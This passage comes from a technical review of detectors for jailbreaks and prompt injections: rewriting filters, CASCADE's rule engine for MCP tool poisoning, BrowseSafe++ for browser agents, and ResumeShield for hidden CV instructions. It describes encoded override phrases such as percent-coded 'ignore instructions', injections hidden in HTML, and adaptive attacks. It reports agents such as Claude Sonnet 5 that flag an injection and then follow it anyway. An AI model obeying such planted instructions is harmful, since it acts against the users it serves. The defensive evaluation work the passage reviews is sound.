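| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | RLM-JB with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 59.57% | 98.00% |
| False-positive rate | 1.67% | 2.00% |
| Precision | 100.00% | 98.99% |

The gain of 38 percentage points cannot be credited to decoding or reassembly. The attack prompts came from AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts in readable prose. It does not encode them or scatter them across a text, so those two steps had little or nothing to undo. The gain could come from the chunking, the workers' instructions or the additional model calls, and the paper has no ablation to separate these.

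The size of the gain is also in doubt because the figures for GPT-5.2 on its own are inconsistent. A precision of 100% means no false positives, which contradicts the reported false-positive rate of 1.67%. No whole number of prompts out of 400 gives 59.57%, so the baseline may come from a different test set. The figures for RLM-JB are consistent, with 392 of 400 attacks detected and 4 of 200 harmless prompts wrongly flagged. Four errors in 200 are compatible with a true false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 5%, and the rate on real traffic may differ because a language model wrote the harmless prompts.

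Shavit also reports perfect detection and no false alarms on prompt injections from a public catalogue, but does not say how many prompts were tested. The source cited for the catalogue is an article on jailbreaking Gemini 3, so some of these prompts may have been jailbreaks. The system took up to three times as long as GPT-5.2 alone.

### Rewriting by a model

When no exact rule can undo a transformation, a language model can approximately reverse it by rewriting the text in plain words. The model may be able to restore scrambled letters or join the pieces of a split request. It can also remove a fictional story wrapped around a harmful question, which no decoding table can do. However, the rewrite is not guaranteed to keep the original meaning.

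SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and aggregates the results, while SemanticSmooth paraphrases the prompt five times and takes a majority vote. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026), a later jailbreak filter, instead compares the apparent risk of the original prompt with that of its rewrites. A model rewrites the prompt five times to state its aim more directly, with instructions not to add new aims or soften harmful ones. Four smaller models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10.

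Let S₀ be the average of the four scores for the original, and S₁ to S₅ the averages for the five rewrites. The system computes

Δ = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅) / 5 − S₀.

A positive Δ means that the request looks more dangerous in plain words, which suggests that its original wording was hiding something. The system then applies these rules in order:

1. If S₀ or any rewrite's score is at least 6, block the prompt.
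2. If all six scores are below 3, pass the original on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, if Δ is positive, send the target model the riskiest rewrite with a warning.
4. Otherwise, send the original with a warning.

The first rule is the union rule with a threshold of 6. Suppose the original scores 3.5 and the rewrites score 4, 4.5, 5, 4.5 and 5.5. No score reaches 6, but the rewrites average 4.7, so Δ is 1.2. The target model therefore receives the rewrite that scored 5.5. Wang and colleagues choose the riskiest version because the target model is more likely to recognise it as harmful and refuse. However, a user with a harmless request may get an answer to a harsher version of it.

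The tests used 300 harmful requests, each disguised by three jailbreak methods, and 300 harmless requests that look harmful. UniAttack and DeepInception wrap a request in a misleading context, and CIPHER encodes it with a cipher. One target model had lost most of its safety training, while the other, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still refused many harmful requests by itself. The first three rows of the table give the share of attacks that failed to produce harmful output.

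| Test | Llama-3-8B-Uncensored, full system | Same, without rewriting | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full system | Same, without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAttack | 91.00% | 41.58% | 100% | 49.01% |
| DeepInception | 98.33% | 47.03% | 100% | 90.59% |
| CIPHER | 85.00% | 63.37% | 100% | 53.96% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.00% | 8.47% | 12.00% | 16.50% |

Unlike the RLM-JB test, this one includes an ablation, which shows that rewriting has a large effect. On the Llama model, rewriting raised the average share of failed attacks from 50.66% to 91.44% without increasing refusals of harmless requests. It helped least against CIPHER on that model, which suggests that it is better at removing misleading context than at decoding. No test of the three methods included shuffled words or scrambled letters.

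These success rates count an attack as stopped if the system detects it or the target model refuses it, so they don't measure recall. Wang and colleagues state that the system itself identifies nearly 93% of attacks, so the 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash depends partly on that model's refusals.

The results also depend on the choice of scoring models. With a single scorer, the system refused 37% of the harmless requests on the Llama model and 50% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Adding a fifth scorer reduced success against CIPHER on the Llama model from 85% to 66% and raised refusals from 8% to 32%. Five rewrites and four scorers worked best in these comparisons, so performance on new attacks may be somewhat lower.

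Scoring six texts with four models takes 24 model runs per prompt, plus the rewriting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may require far more hardware than a single classifier, but they give no timings.

### When the rewriter obeys or erases the payload

A rewriter is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so it can be prompt-injected itself, unlike a function that reverses letters the same way in any text. If the rewriter follows an instruction in the text to output a harmless sentence, all five rewrites may look safe. Generating several rewrites gives little protection, because the same model writes them all and may make the same mistake each time.

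Scoring the original as well as the rewrites limits the damage. If the original scored 5 and the five rewrites each scored 1, Δ would be −4 and SRD-GUARD would send the original with a warning. The detector would lose the benefit of rewriting but could still act on the original's score. A system that checked only the rewrite would have only the low score. A large fall in risk could itself be a warning sign, although SRD-GUARD treats all negative values of Δ alike. A rule that flagged large falls would need testing on harmless prompts, whose scores may also fall when the wording becomes clearer.

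A rewriter can also erase a payload without obeying it. SRD-GUARD's rewriter looks for a prompt's main aim and removes unnecessary context, which suits jailbreaks because the harmful request is the main aim. But an indirect prompt injection may be one sentence in a long article about gardening, and a rewriter that states the article's main point would probably drop that sentence. Asking the rewriter to list every instruction, passage by passage, would suit indirect injections better. Wang and colleagues tested neither indirect injections nor attacks aimed at the rewriter, so their results do not show how often it would obey or erase a payload.

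## CASCADE: one rule engine run on four versions of each input

A language model that rewrites an attacker's text can end up following instructions in it, which a fixed set of rules cannot do. In *CASCADE*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) describe and audit a detector whose rule engine checks four versions of each input. CASCADE protects applications that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting language models to external tools. With MCP, attackers can also plant a prompt injection in a tool's output or in the tool description that the model reads. Planting one in the description is called *tool poisoning*.

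CASCADE's rule engine can work alone. The full pipeline also compares each input with stored examples and can refer doubtful cases to a human.

### How the rule engine builds its views

The standalone engine normalises the text with NFKD, which makes the same replacements as NFKC but leaves accents as separate characters. It also replaces look-alikes and leetspeak with ordinary letters, and it applies seven decoders. It then runs 93 patterns on each of four views:

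- the original text
- the normalised text
- a version with runs of repeated characters shortened
- a lower-case version

The patterns fall into seven categories, including overriding instructions, revealing secrets and misusing tools. Sixteen patterns target jailbreaks. Some patterns are phrases that innocent users also write, such as "summarize this email". The engine also gives weight to suspicious phrases and random-looking text, and it flags any input with a risk score above 50.

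The audit's test collection includes the word "ignore" written in percent codes, where a percent sign and two base-16 digits stand for one character (%69 is the letter i). The table shows how the engine processes a phrase containing this word, with "ignore instructions" as a simplified pattern.

| View | Text that the pattern checks | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | %69%67%6E%6F%72%65 instructions | No |
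| Normalised and decoded | ignore instructions | Yes |
| Repeated characters shortened | ignore instructions | Yes |
| Lower case | ignore instructions | Yes |

Without the percent decoder, the rule engine would miss the phrase in all four views. The decoder makes the phrase detectable in each of the last three, so removing just one of those views would not change the result.

The order of the steps can matter. A common leetspeak table turns 7 into t, which would change %67, the code for g, into the invalid code %6t. A program should therefore decode percent codes before it replaces digits, or decode a separate copy.

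Shortening runs of repeated characters is meant to catch stretched spellings such as "ignooore", but no single limit works for every word. Reducing every run to one letter turns "ignooore" into "ignore", but it also turns "folllow" into "folow", which doesn't match CASCADE's pattern "follow its footer". Allowing two letters turns "folllow" into "follow", but "ignooore" becomes "ignoore". Catching both requires two versions of the input, or patterns that tolerate repeated letters.

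The lower-case view helps only if the patterns are case-sensitive. Many pattern-matching programs can ignore case, and when they do, this view adds nothing.

### Results on 5,000 records

The test collection has 3,479 attacks and 1,521 benign records. Only 158 of the attacks are labelled "prompt injection", and most of the others are labelled "semantic attack" or "tool poisoning". The collection does not define these labels, so the results apply to prompt injection and tool poisoning together.

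| Configuration | Recall | False-positive rate | Requests denied outright | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 61.05% | 6.05% | 2,216 | 0.63 ms |
| Full pipeline | 94.77% | 11.70% | 51 | 11.59 ms |
| Full pipeline with a review model | 94.77% | 11.70% | 1,543 | 34.36 ms |

The rule engine's 0.63 milliseconds cover the normalisation, the decoders and the patterns on all four views, and 95% of requests took no more than 2.52 milliseconds. DecipherGuard's letter shifts alone took 37 milliseconds. Extra views therefore add little time when the detector is a list of patterns.

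The engine did best on attacks with telltale words. It caught 91.5% of attempts to extract data, which often mention passwords or keys, and 84.2% of the records labelled as prompt injections. It caught 59.9% of tool poisoning and 52.5% of semantic attacks, many of which put the instruction in ordinary language, where the engine's transformations would not help.

The pipeline can allow a request, refer it to a human or deny it, and its recall of 94.77% counts referrals as detections. It denied 51 requests, of which 28 were attacks and 23 were benign. If only denials counted as detections, its recall would be 0.8% and its false-positive rate 1.5%. The rule engine has no referral option, so each of its flags is a denial.

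The pipeline sent 68.5% of test requests to a human. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş consider this a serious drawback that recall and false-positive rates don't show. The share would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because 70% of the test requests were attacks. The pipeline referred 155 of the 1,521 benign requests, or about 10%. At that rate, 100,000 benign requests would still produce roughly 10,000 referrals. The researchers recommend that anyone testing a detector with more than two outcomes report how often each outcome occurs.

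The review model, a local copy of Llama 3, examined about a third of the requests, taking 2.5 seconds for each. It changed 1,492 referrals to denials, 49 of them for benign requests. This did not affect recall or the false-positive rate, because referrals and denials both count as detections. The model also classified 90 requests as harmless, but a rule in the pipeline kept all of them in the queue. Releasing them would have removed 57 false alarms and let through 33 more attacks.

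### Why the comparison does not isolate the views

The pipeline's recall is 33.7 percentage points higher than the standalone rule engine's, and its false-positive rate is 5.7 points higher. The pipeline has a semantic stage, which turns a text into a vector and compares it with 565 stored examples, but it also uses a different rule module, so the semantic stage may not account for all of either difference. On its own, that rule module flagged 52.66% of the benign inputs, almost nine times the standalone engine's rate.

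The pipeline uses that module's output as one signal among several. The module flagged 801 benign inputs and the whole pipeline flagged 178, so the later stages must have cleared at least 623. The rule engine and the pipeline therefore differ in their rules, in the semantic stage and in how they reach a decision. They also fail on different texts, since the pipeline allowed 57 of the 92 benign records that the rule engine had wrongly flagged but added 143 new false alarms, including a question about repairing a cracked pipe.

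To measure the effect of the semantic stage, a developer would have to run the pipeline's own rule module with and without that stage, using the same decision rule. This comparison would still not test the effect of using four views of each input.

The audit doesn't report results for any view or decoder separately. The 61.05% recall is for the complete engine, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the patterns would have caught in the original text alone. About 23% of the records, including homoglyph tests, contain characters outside basic English text, but a separate result for those records would still combine every view.

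The first preprint reported the rule engine's figures as those of the complete system. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found the mistake when they reran the code. They now publish the decision for every record, which lets other researchers check the totals.

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) leave the same gap in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. Their rules check a single string, after Unicode normalisation and decoding. The input layer combines these rules with a trained classifier and, on its own, reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 71.4% to 44.2%. Because the ablation removes whole layers, it cannot separate the contribution of decoding from that of the classifier.

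One of that paper's other figures looks wrong. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 5.1% for the input layer alone and 4.8% with two more layers added. But it counts a false positive whenever any layer blocks or alters a harmless query, so adding layers can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged.

### Fixed wrappers and fitted thresholds

The researchers made almost half of the records in the CASCADE collection by placing existing texts inside fixed wrappers, such as a phrase stating that a user had requested a tool. The rule engine caught 73.71% of the wrapped attacks but only 43.48% of the unwrapped ones. A baseline that used only the wrapper reached 72.84% recall, compared with 61.05% for the rule engine. High recall on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a detector has recognised the payload.

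This affects the decoders in particular, because one of the wrappers contains the percent-coded "ignore". A decoder that reveals that word can catch every attack in that wrapper, whatever the text inside. In an ablation on this collection, the percent decoder might then appear to add many detections that all came from one repeated phrase.

The overall recall also depends on how many wrapped records the researchers chose to make. Doubling the number of wrapped attacks, at the same detection rate, would raise the rule engine's recall from 61.05% to about 65.2%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore recommend reporting recall separately for original and generated material. The pipeline did much worse on standalone text, where its recall fell to 85.84% and its false-positive rate rose to 21.13%.

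Exact copies make up 27% of the records, but removing them changed each measure by no more than half a percentage point. The test collection also contains 73% of the pipeline's stored examples word for word. Removing the affected records slightly improved the results, so the overlap does not seem to have inflated them.

The thresholds are a bigger concern, because the researchers set them using the same records they used for testing. Thresholds chosen this way can fit quirks of those records, so results on new data may be worse. The reported confidence intervals do not account for this effect. For example, the 95% interval for the rule engine's recall, 59.4–62.7%, covers only random variation from sampling records.

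The researchers worked out from the published scores that the pipeline had used a threshold of 0.36 for referring requests. The code contained four candidate thresholds (0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49), and the deployment files selected 0.42. However, two rules in the pipeline move certain scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold. There were 158 records at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34, and only a threshold of 0.36 explains both clusters.

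### Testing one view at a time

A proper test would keep the detector and the texts the same and change only the views:

1. Collect attacks and harmless texts, and divide them into two halves. Keep every version of a text in the same half.
2. Prepare each text in plain form, in each encoding, and in plain form with the same wrapper that surrounds the encoded version.
3. Run the patterns on the raw view alone, then on the raw view plus one added view or decoder at a time. Also run the complete engine with one component removed at a time.
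4. For each of these configurations, use the first half to set a threshold at which the whole detector flags a fixed share of harmless texts, such as 1%.
5. On the second half, measure recall separately for plain attacks and for each encoding, and check that the false-positive rate is still close to the target.

The wrapped plain text in step 2 follows Zhang and colleagues' study of how chat models refuse encoded requests. Homoglyphs seemed to make the models worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones, but this condition showed that the wrapper was the cause on two of the four models. In a test of CASCADE, the same condition would show how many detections come from the wrapper alone.

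The harmless texts need encoded examples too, such as web addresses with percent codes, images stored as Base64, and documentation that explains an encoding. *MIRAGE* (2026) includes a small test of this kind for a different sort of detector, a probe on a model's internal vectors. In one model, the probe raised no false alarms on 46 harmless scenarios, such as explanations of Base64 and ROT13. With so few scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

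The harmless texts should also be varied, because pattern rules tend to fail on particular kinds of writing. The payment-agent scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* raised six false alarms, two on Hebrew texts, two on code examples that mentioned payments, and two on numbered tutorials.

Step 3 adds each component to the raw view and removes each from the complete engine because views overlap. In the traced example, adding any one decoded view to the raw text would catch the attack, but removing one from the complete engine would make no difference. A developer who only removed views might conclude that all three were useless. CASCADE has seven decoders and three added views, so the plan requires 22 configurations, including the raw view alone and the complete engine. At the engine's measured speed of 1,077 requests per second, running all of them on 5,000 records would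 take less than two minutes.

Fixing the false-positive rate in step 4 makes the comparison fair, because at an unchanged threshold even a view that flagged texts at random would seem to improve recall. The mix of harmless texts affects the threshold, so it should resemble the traffic the detector will receive. If half the harmless texts were encoded but almost none of the real traffic was, the threshold would probably be too strict.

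Whether a view is worth adding then depends on how common encoded attacks are. Suppose it raises recall on encoded attacks by g but, by requiring a stricter threshold, lowers recall on plain attacks by l. If a share p of all attacks is encoded, the change in overall recall is

p · g − (1 − p) · l,

which is positive when p is greater than l / (g + l). For instance, if a decoded view gained 51 percentage points on encoded attacks and cost 2 points on plain ones, it would improve overall recall once more than about 3.8% of attacks were encoded.

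If a trained classifier replaced the patterns, the result would also depend on the training data. When Mady and colleagues tested detectors of AI-written text, for instance, normalising the checked text helped a classifier trained on normalised text far more than one trained on raw text. A developer who tests views with a trained classifier should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the training data changes.

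## BrowseSafe++: detecting injections in three text versions of the same web page

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each view separately, unlike the audit of CASCADE. Its benchmark tests detection of indirect prompt injections aimed at *browser agents*, AI systems that read web pages and act on them for a user. Each attacked page comes in several machine-readable forms that are meant to contain the same injection.

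### Four forms of a web page

A browser receives a page as HTML, code that contains the text and instructions for displaying it. It also contains much that visitors never see, such as programmers' comments, hidden elements and attributes (extra values attached to an element). HTML is long, so many agents read a shorter version of the page. One is Markdown, plain text with simple marks for headings and links. Another is the *accessibility tree*, a structured description of the page that browsers build for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, gives agents this tree. Other agents work from a screenshot.

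Each text version keeps different parts of the page. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* explains what the tree leaves out, and Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* describes a service that converts pages to Markdown for AI systems.

| Text on the page | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the code | Yes | Usually no | No | No |
| Element that the page's styling hides completely | Yes | Depends on the converter | No | No |
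| Text positioned off the screen | Yes | Depends on the converter | Yes | No |
| Visible text marked as hidden from screen readers | Yes | Usually yes | No | Yes |
| Page footer | Yes | Not with Cloudflare's service | Yes | Yes |
| Page description in the metadata | Yes | Yes with Cloudflare's service | No | No |
| Words inside a picture | No | No | No, unless the page describes them | Yes |

However, a hidden element can reach the accessibility tree if it labels a visible one. Cloudflare's service also keeps structured data meant for search engines, so an agent reading the Markdown sees text that visitors don't.

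The text versions may not come from the same page. Search Engine Land describes a demonstration by the consultant David McSweeney in which a request for Markdown identified the client as an AI agent, so the website could return different HTML for conversion to Markdown. A detector should build its text versions from the copy that the agent will read, because a second download may differ.

The benchmark's predecessor, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), tested only HTML. It found that detectors did better on hidden injections than on visible ones. Balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of benign pages correctly passed) was 91.6% for injections in data attributes, 90.9% for those in comments and about 75% for those in rewritten paragraphs. But the hidden injections were inserted as ready-made text, while a language model wrote the visible ones to match the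 page, so wording may explain as much of the gap as position.

### Attacked pages and their clean copies

Chen and colleagues built the new benchmark in several steps:

1. Collect pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and that a classifier or a list of 25 patterns had marked as suspicious.
2. Ask three language models, twice each, whether the page contains an injection. Keep the page if at least four of the six answers are yes.
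3. Rewrite the rest of the page to remove private information and real names, but leave the injection unchanged.
4. Make two copies of the page, one with the injection and one without.
5. Convert both copies to Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Check that the injection appears in every form of the attacked copy and that every form of the clean copy looks benign. If either check fails, move the injection and try again, up to three times.

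This produced 32,187 pairs, and another 6,488 came from the earlier benchmark. Of the 38,675 total, 9,175 are for testing. Without pairs, attacked and clean pages could differ in topic or layout, and a detector might learn those differences instead of recognising injections.

The check in step 5 makes the views comparable. If a converter deleted a comment that contained the injection, a detector reading the Markdown would correctly find nothing, and its lower recall would be due to the converter. When the whole injection survives in every view, a drop in recall between views should come from the format.

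Two details weaken that inference slightly. The benchmark labels 246 injections as HTML comments and 712 as data attributes, neither of which can appear in a screenshot. Perhaps the labels record where the injections were before step 5 moved them, but the paper does not explain this. The language models also received at most 40,000 characters of Markdown, so an injection near the end of a very long page may have been cut off. Chen and colleagues do not report how many pages exceeded the limit.

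The test is probably easier than real traffic because the selection in steps 1 and 2 excluded any injection that neither the classifier nor the patterns detected.

The annotations list 80 languages, though English appears in 89% of the injections and 78% of the pages. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, usually because an English injection is on a non-English page. BrowseSafe++ does not report detection results by language.

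### How the format changed detection

Chen and colleagues gave sixteen language models the same detection prompt and one view of a page at a time. They report accuracy and false-positive rates. Because half the pages contain an attack, recall equals 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate. The table shows five of the detectors, including BrowseSafe-Guard, which Chen and colleagues trained. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

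| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0%, 1.4% | 93.8%, 7.4% | 91.9%, 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5%, 14.3% | 96.7%, 15.1% | 96.1%, 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6%, 21.0% | 97.1%, 21.2% | 96.8%, 19.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 76.7%, 17.3% | 60.5%, 11.4% | 69.1%, 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6%, 30.3% | 62.0%, 14.8% | 73.7%, 35.0% |

The format made almost no difference to the recall of the two strongest models, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS missed many more attacks in Markdown. GPT-OSS also raised half as many false alarms in Markdown as in HTML, and its accuracy was slightly higher. So part of its lower recall comes from flagging fewer pages overall, with or without attacks, and a different threshold might recover that part.

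The effect also depended on the type of attack. Recall in Markdown fell by 13.69 to 15.91 percentage points for three types: instructions that override the user's preferences, false offers of tools, and attempts to give the agent a new role. It fell by only 4.17 points for explicit commands to ignore previous instructions. Chen and colleagues do not name the model behind these figures or say whether they are averages. The figures are unlikely to be for GPT-6 Astra, because its overall recall did not fall. The three types make up 44% of the test attacks, so falls of that size should have lowered its overall recall by about six points.

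To rank the detectors, Chen and colleagues use *F1*, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pages that really contain an injection:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the sixteen models in every text view, but the order below it changed from view to view. GPT-5.5 ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 on HTML but below both on Markdown. Across seventeen detectors, including BrowseSafe-Guard, the HTML and Markdown rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.79, so about one in ten pairs of detectors swapped order. Some of these swaps were between detectors only about a point apart.

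F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test, so the detector with the higher score can be the worse choice in practice. On HTML, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 88.85 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 86.50, but Gemini flagged 22.7% of clean pages and Opus flagged 4.0%. Most pages on the real web are clean, so Opus would probably be the better choice there.

### What combining the views would add

GPT-OSS flagged 73.7% of attacks in its best text version and 87.68% in at least one of the three, so the union rule added 14 percentage points. It flagged 16.2% of all attacks in only one version, which is 18.49% of the attacks it detected.

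The published figures also reveal the rest of the overlap. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the percentages of attacks flagged in exactly one, two and three views. They add up to 87.7. Adding the recalls of the three views counts each attack once for every view that flags it, so

a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ = 73.6 + 62.0 + 73.7 = 209.3.

With a₁ = 16.2, this gives roughly a₂ = 21 and a₃ = 50. GPT-OSS therefore caught about half of the attacks in all three views and about 12% in none.

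Chen and colleagues do not report the combined false-positive rate. The separate rates imply that it is between 35.0% and 80.1%, and it would be 61.4% if the errors were independent.

If GPT-OSS checked only the HTML and a program then flagged at random 53% of the pages it didn't flag, recall would also reach 87.7%, with a false-positive rate of 67.5%. The extra views are better than random flagging only if the combined false-positive rate is below 67.5%, and the possible range includes values above and below that.

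The evidence is clearer for DeepSeek, whose recall rose by 9.38 points to about 86% under the union rule. Random flagging would need a false-positive rate of 50.5% to match this gain, while DeepSeek's combined rate cannot exceed 40.9%. So the additional views carry information here, but the detector would still flag at least 17% of clean pages.

Combining the views looks like a mistake for BrowseSafe-Guard at the thresholds in the table. It already catches 98.0% of attacks in HTML, so the other two views could add at most two percentage points, and they would raise the false-positive rate from 1.35% to at least 7.40%. Stricter thresholds for the added views could reduce the false positives, but the gain in detection would still be small.

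Extra views may help more on real pages than the benchmark suggests. They help most when the payload is in the format the agent reads but missing from the one the detector reads, and step 5 is designed to exclude such cases.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the union rule to five different text detectors on passages from web pages. Compared with the best single detector, this raised average recall from 27.65% to 30.78% and the false-positive rate from 0.11% to 1.70%. The combined false-positive rate was nearly the sum of the separate ones because the detectors flagged different harmless passages. One detector reading three versions of the same page may repeat more of its errors, but nobody has measured this on the BrowseSafe++ pages.

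### One small detector for three text views

BrowseSafe-Guard's text detector is a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It uses the same weights for HTML, Markdown and accessibility trees.

In training, Chen and colleagues crop each attacked page around the injection and take the matching part of the clean copy. The model gives each crop a score f, higher for likely attacks. Training reduces two penalties. The first applies to wrong or uncertain classifications of either crop. The second depends on the difference between the two scores:

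0.75 × ln(1 + e^(0.5 − f(attacked) + f(clean))).

If the attacked crop scores 2 and the clean one scores 1, this penalty is about 0.36. If the gap grows to 4, it falls to 0.02. The model therefore learns to score a page higher with the injection than without it, even though both versions contain the same buttons, menus and help text.

In use, the detector doesn't know where an injection might be, so it searches the whole page:

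1. Convert the page to one of the three text formats.
2. Cut the result into overlapping windows of 512 tokens.
3. Score every window.
4. Take the highest score as the score for the page.
5. Compare that score with a threshold set separately for each format.

Taking the maximum applies the union rule to the windows, so the score does not depend on where the injection appears. As with chunks, the detector can miss an injection spread over distant parts of a page, and false alarms can accumulate across windows. Chen and colleagues account for the false alarms by choosing thresholds on page scores, which already reflect this accumulation.

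| View | F1 | False-positive rate | F1 at a stricter threshold | False-positive rate at that threshold | Time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98.19 | 0.83% | 213 ms |
| Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | 90.58 | 0.88% | 81 ms |
| Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 5.77% | 90.39 | 1.24% | 144 ms |

Checking all three views one after another on the same hardware would take about 437 milliseconds. Running the detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models.

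The false-positive rates are still high for ordinary browsing. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, the detector would raise about 79 false alarms on Markdown and 14 on HTML for each attack it caught. The stricter threshold would reduce the Markdown figure to about 11, but recall would fall from 93.8% to about 83.5%.

The detector's advantage on HTML is hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's F1 was almost identical in all three views, so HTML does not seem to be easier in general. HTML may contain evidence that a trained model learns to use, such as styling that hides text. Alternatively, the step that inserted the injections may have left regular traces in the code. The training and test pages went through the same process, so the detector could have learnt those traces. A test on pages that had not gone through this process would help distinguish the two explanations.

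Attackers can also revise an injection after it fails. In a test of this, BrowseSafe-Guard checked the Markdown of each page before an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it. The detector blocked 94.53% of pages with the original injections. But when the attacker could make up to 64 attempts, attacks succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. Nearly all the successful attacks were on pages that the detector had passed. Because of its false alarms, the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (91.21%, down from 97.85%).

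### Screenshots

A second version of BrowseSafe-Guard reads only screenshots. It receives a thumbnail of the page and overlapping full-width strips, and again takes the highest score. It reached an F1 of 93.32, flagged 6.08% of clean pages and took a median of 181 milliseconds. The best prompted model in this test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached an F1 of 78.70 and flagged 28.08% of clean pages. Chen and colleagues tried only four prompted models on screenshots, none of them among the strongest, and did not combine the screenshot detector with the text one.

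Liu and colleagues compared text and image detectors on several known attacks. The best text detector caught less than 1% of the instructions in malicious pop-ups, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, flagged 75% of screenshots that contained them. On another attack, which hid instructions in page elements, one text detector caught all the passages and GPT-4o caught 78% of the screenshots. Neither kind of detector did well on attacks that changed an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice.

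The advantage on pop-ups may come partly from layout. A pop-up greatly changes how a page looks, and the image detector processed the whole page while the text detectors processed single passages. *SnapGuard* (2026) combines a measure of visual stability with suspicious text recovered from the screenshot, and reached an F1 of 0.75 on a different benchmark.

Another option is to give one model several views at once. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) builds its training examples from the user's instruction, a screenshot and the HTML that displays the page's text. A detector that receives these together can detect mismatches between them, unlike one that scores each view separately.

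### Detecting an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also used fifteen of the models as agents. Each agent tried to carry out a user's task on the attacked pages, and a separate model judged whether the agent followed the injection. The researchers then checked whether the agent's model had flagged the Markdown version of the same page when asked only to detect injections.

The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74.15% of these the same model had flagged the page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the injection but still followed it on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B missed the injection and followed it on 18.95% of pages.

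Recall on Markdown averaged about 78% across the fifteen models, so a page on which a model followed the injection was almost as likely to have been flagged as any other attacked page. This comparison is rough because a few models account for many of the cases, but it gives little reason to think that being able to recognise an injection protects a model while it does another task.

The test counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, including a change of tone that only the injection had requested. The agents were also told to finish everything without asking for confirmation. In a separate test that counted an injection as successful only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal, the original injections succeeded on just 2.05% of tasks with Sonnet 5.

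A developer therefore needs to act on the verdict before the agent reads the page. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues replace a flagged page with a short notice that leaves out the malicious text, so the agent can choose another action.

### Hidden text in job applications

When a person will also read the document, a difference between what the person sees and what the model receives can be evidence of an attack. For example, a candidate may hide an instruction in a CV so that the screening model receives it but the recruiter doesn't see it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this mismatch. It searches the document's code for hidden elements, comments and metadata, and its text for invisible characters, words that mix alphabets and phrases addressed to the evaluator.

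Barach tested BrowseSafe++ on 104 synthetic documents. It flagged 68 of the 72 with injections and none of the 32 clean ones, but with so few clean documents, the true false-positive rate could still be about 9%. It caught every concealed injection, even those with unfamiliar wording, because concealment alone was enough to trigger a flag. The scan took about a third of a millisecond per document.

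A separate cleaning process keeps only the text a browser would display, removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike characters and deletes known attack phrases. Barach measured how often an injection changed the decision of a simulated screening program.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Delete known attack phrases | 61.1% |
| Keep only displayed text | 33.3% |
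| All the cleaning steps | 16.7% |
| Mark the CV as data, with no cleaning | 0% |

The 33.3% follows from the test's design. Six of the nine hiding methods put the instruction in text that a browser does not display, so keeping only displayed text removes those six and leaves the other three. Half of the remaining attacks used paraphrases that were not in the list of phrases, which accounts for the 16.7%.

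The last row reflects an assumption more than a result, because Barach programmed the simulated screener to obey instructions outside the marked block and ignore those inside it. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect such a boundary only partly.

Treating hidden text as suspicious would work less well on the web, where harmless pages contain comments, hidden form fields and text meant only for screen readers. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues added such harmless elements to their test pages. Average balanced accuracy was about 90% on pages with none and 81% on pages with three, although only 44 test pages had none. Barach added HTML formatting to some of the clean CVs but does not mention harmless hidden text in any of them.

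The four attacks that ResumeShield's detector missed were all paraphrased instructions in plain, visible text, so comparing the displayed text with the code could not expose them.

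## Injections that no transformation of the input reveals

The injections that ResumeShield's detector missed were already in plain text, so decoding or normalising them would have changed nothing. Transforming the input also fails when a payload takes more computation to recover than the detector has available, or becomes readable only after the detector has finished.

### Plain text that detectors do not recognise

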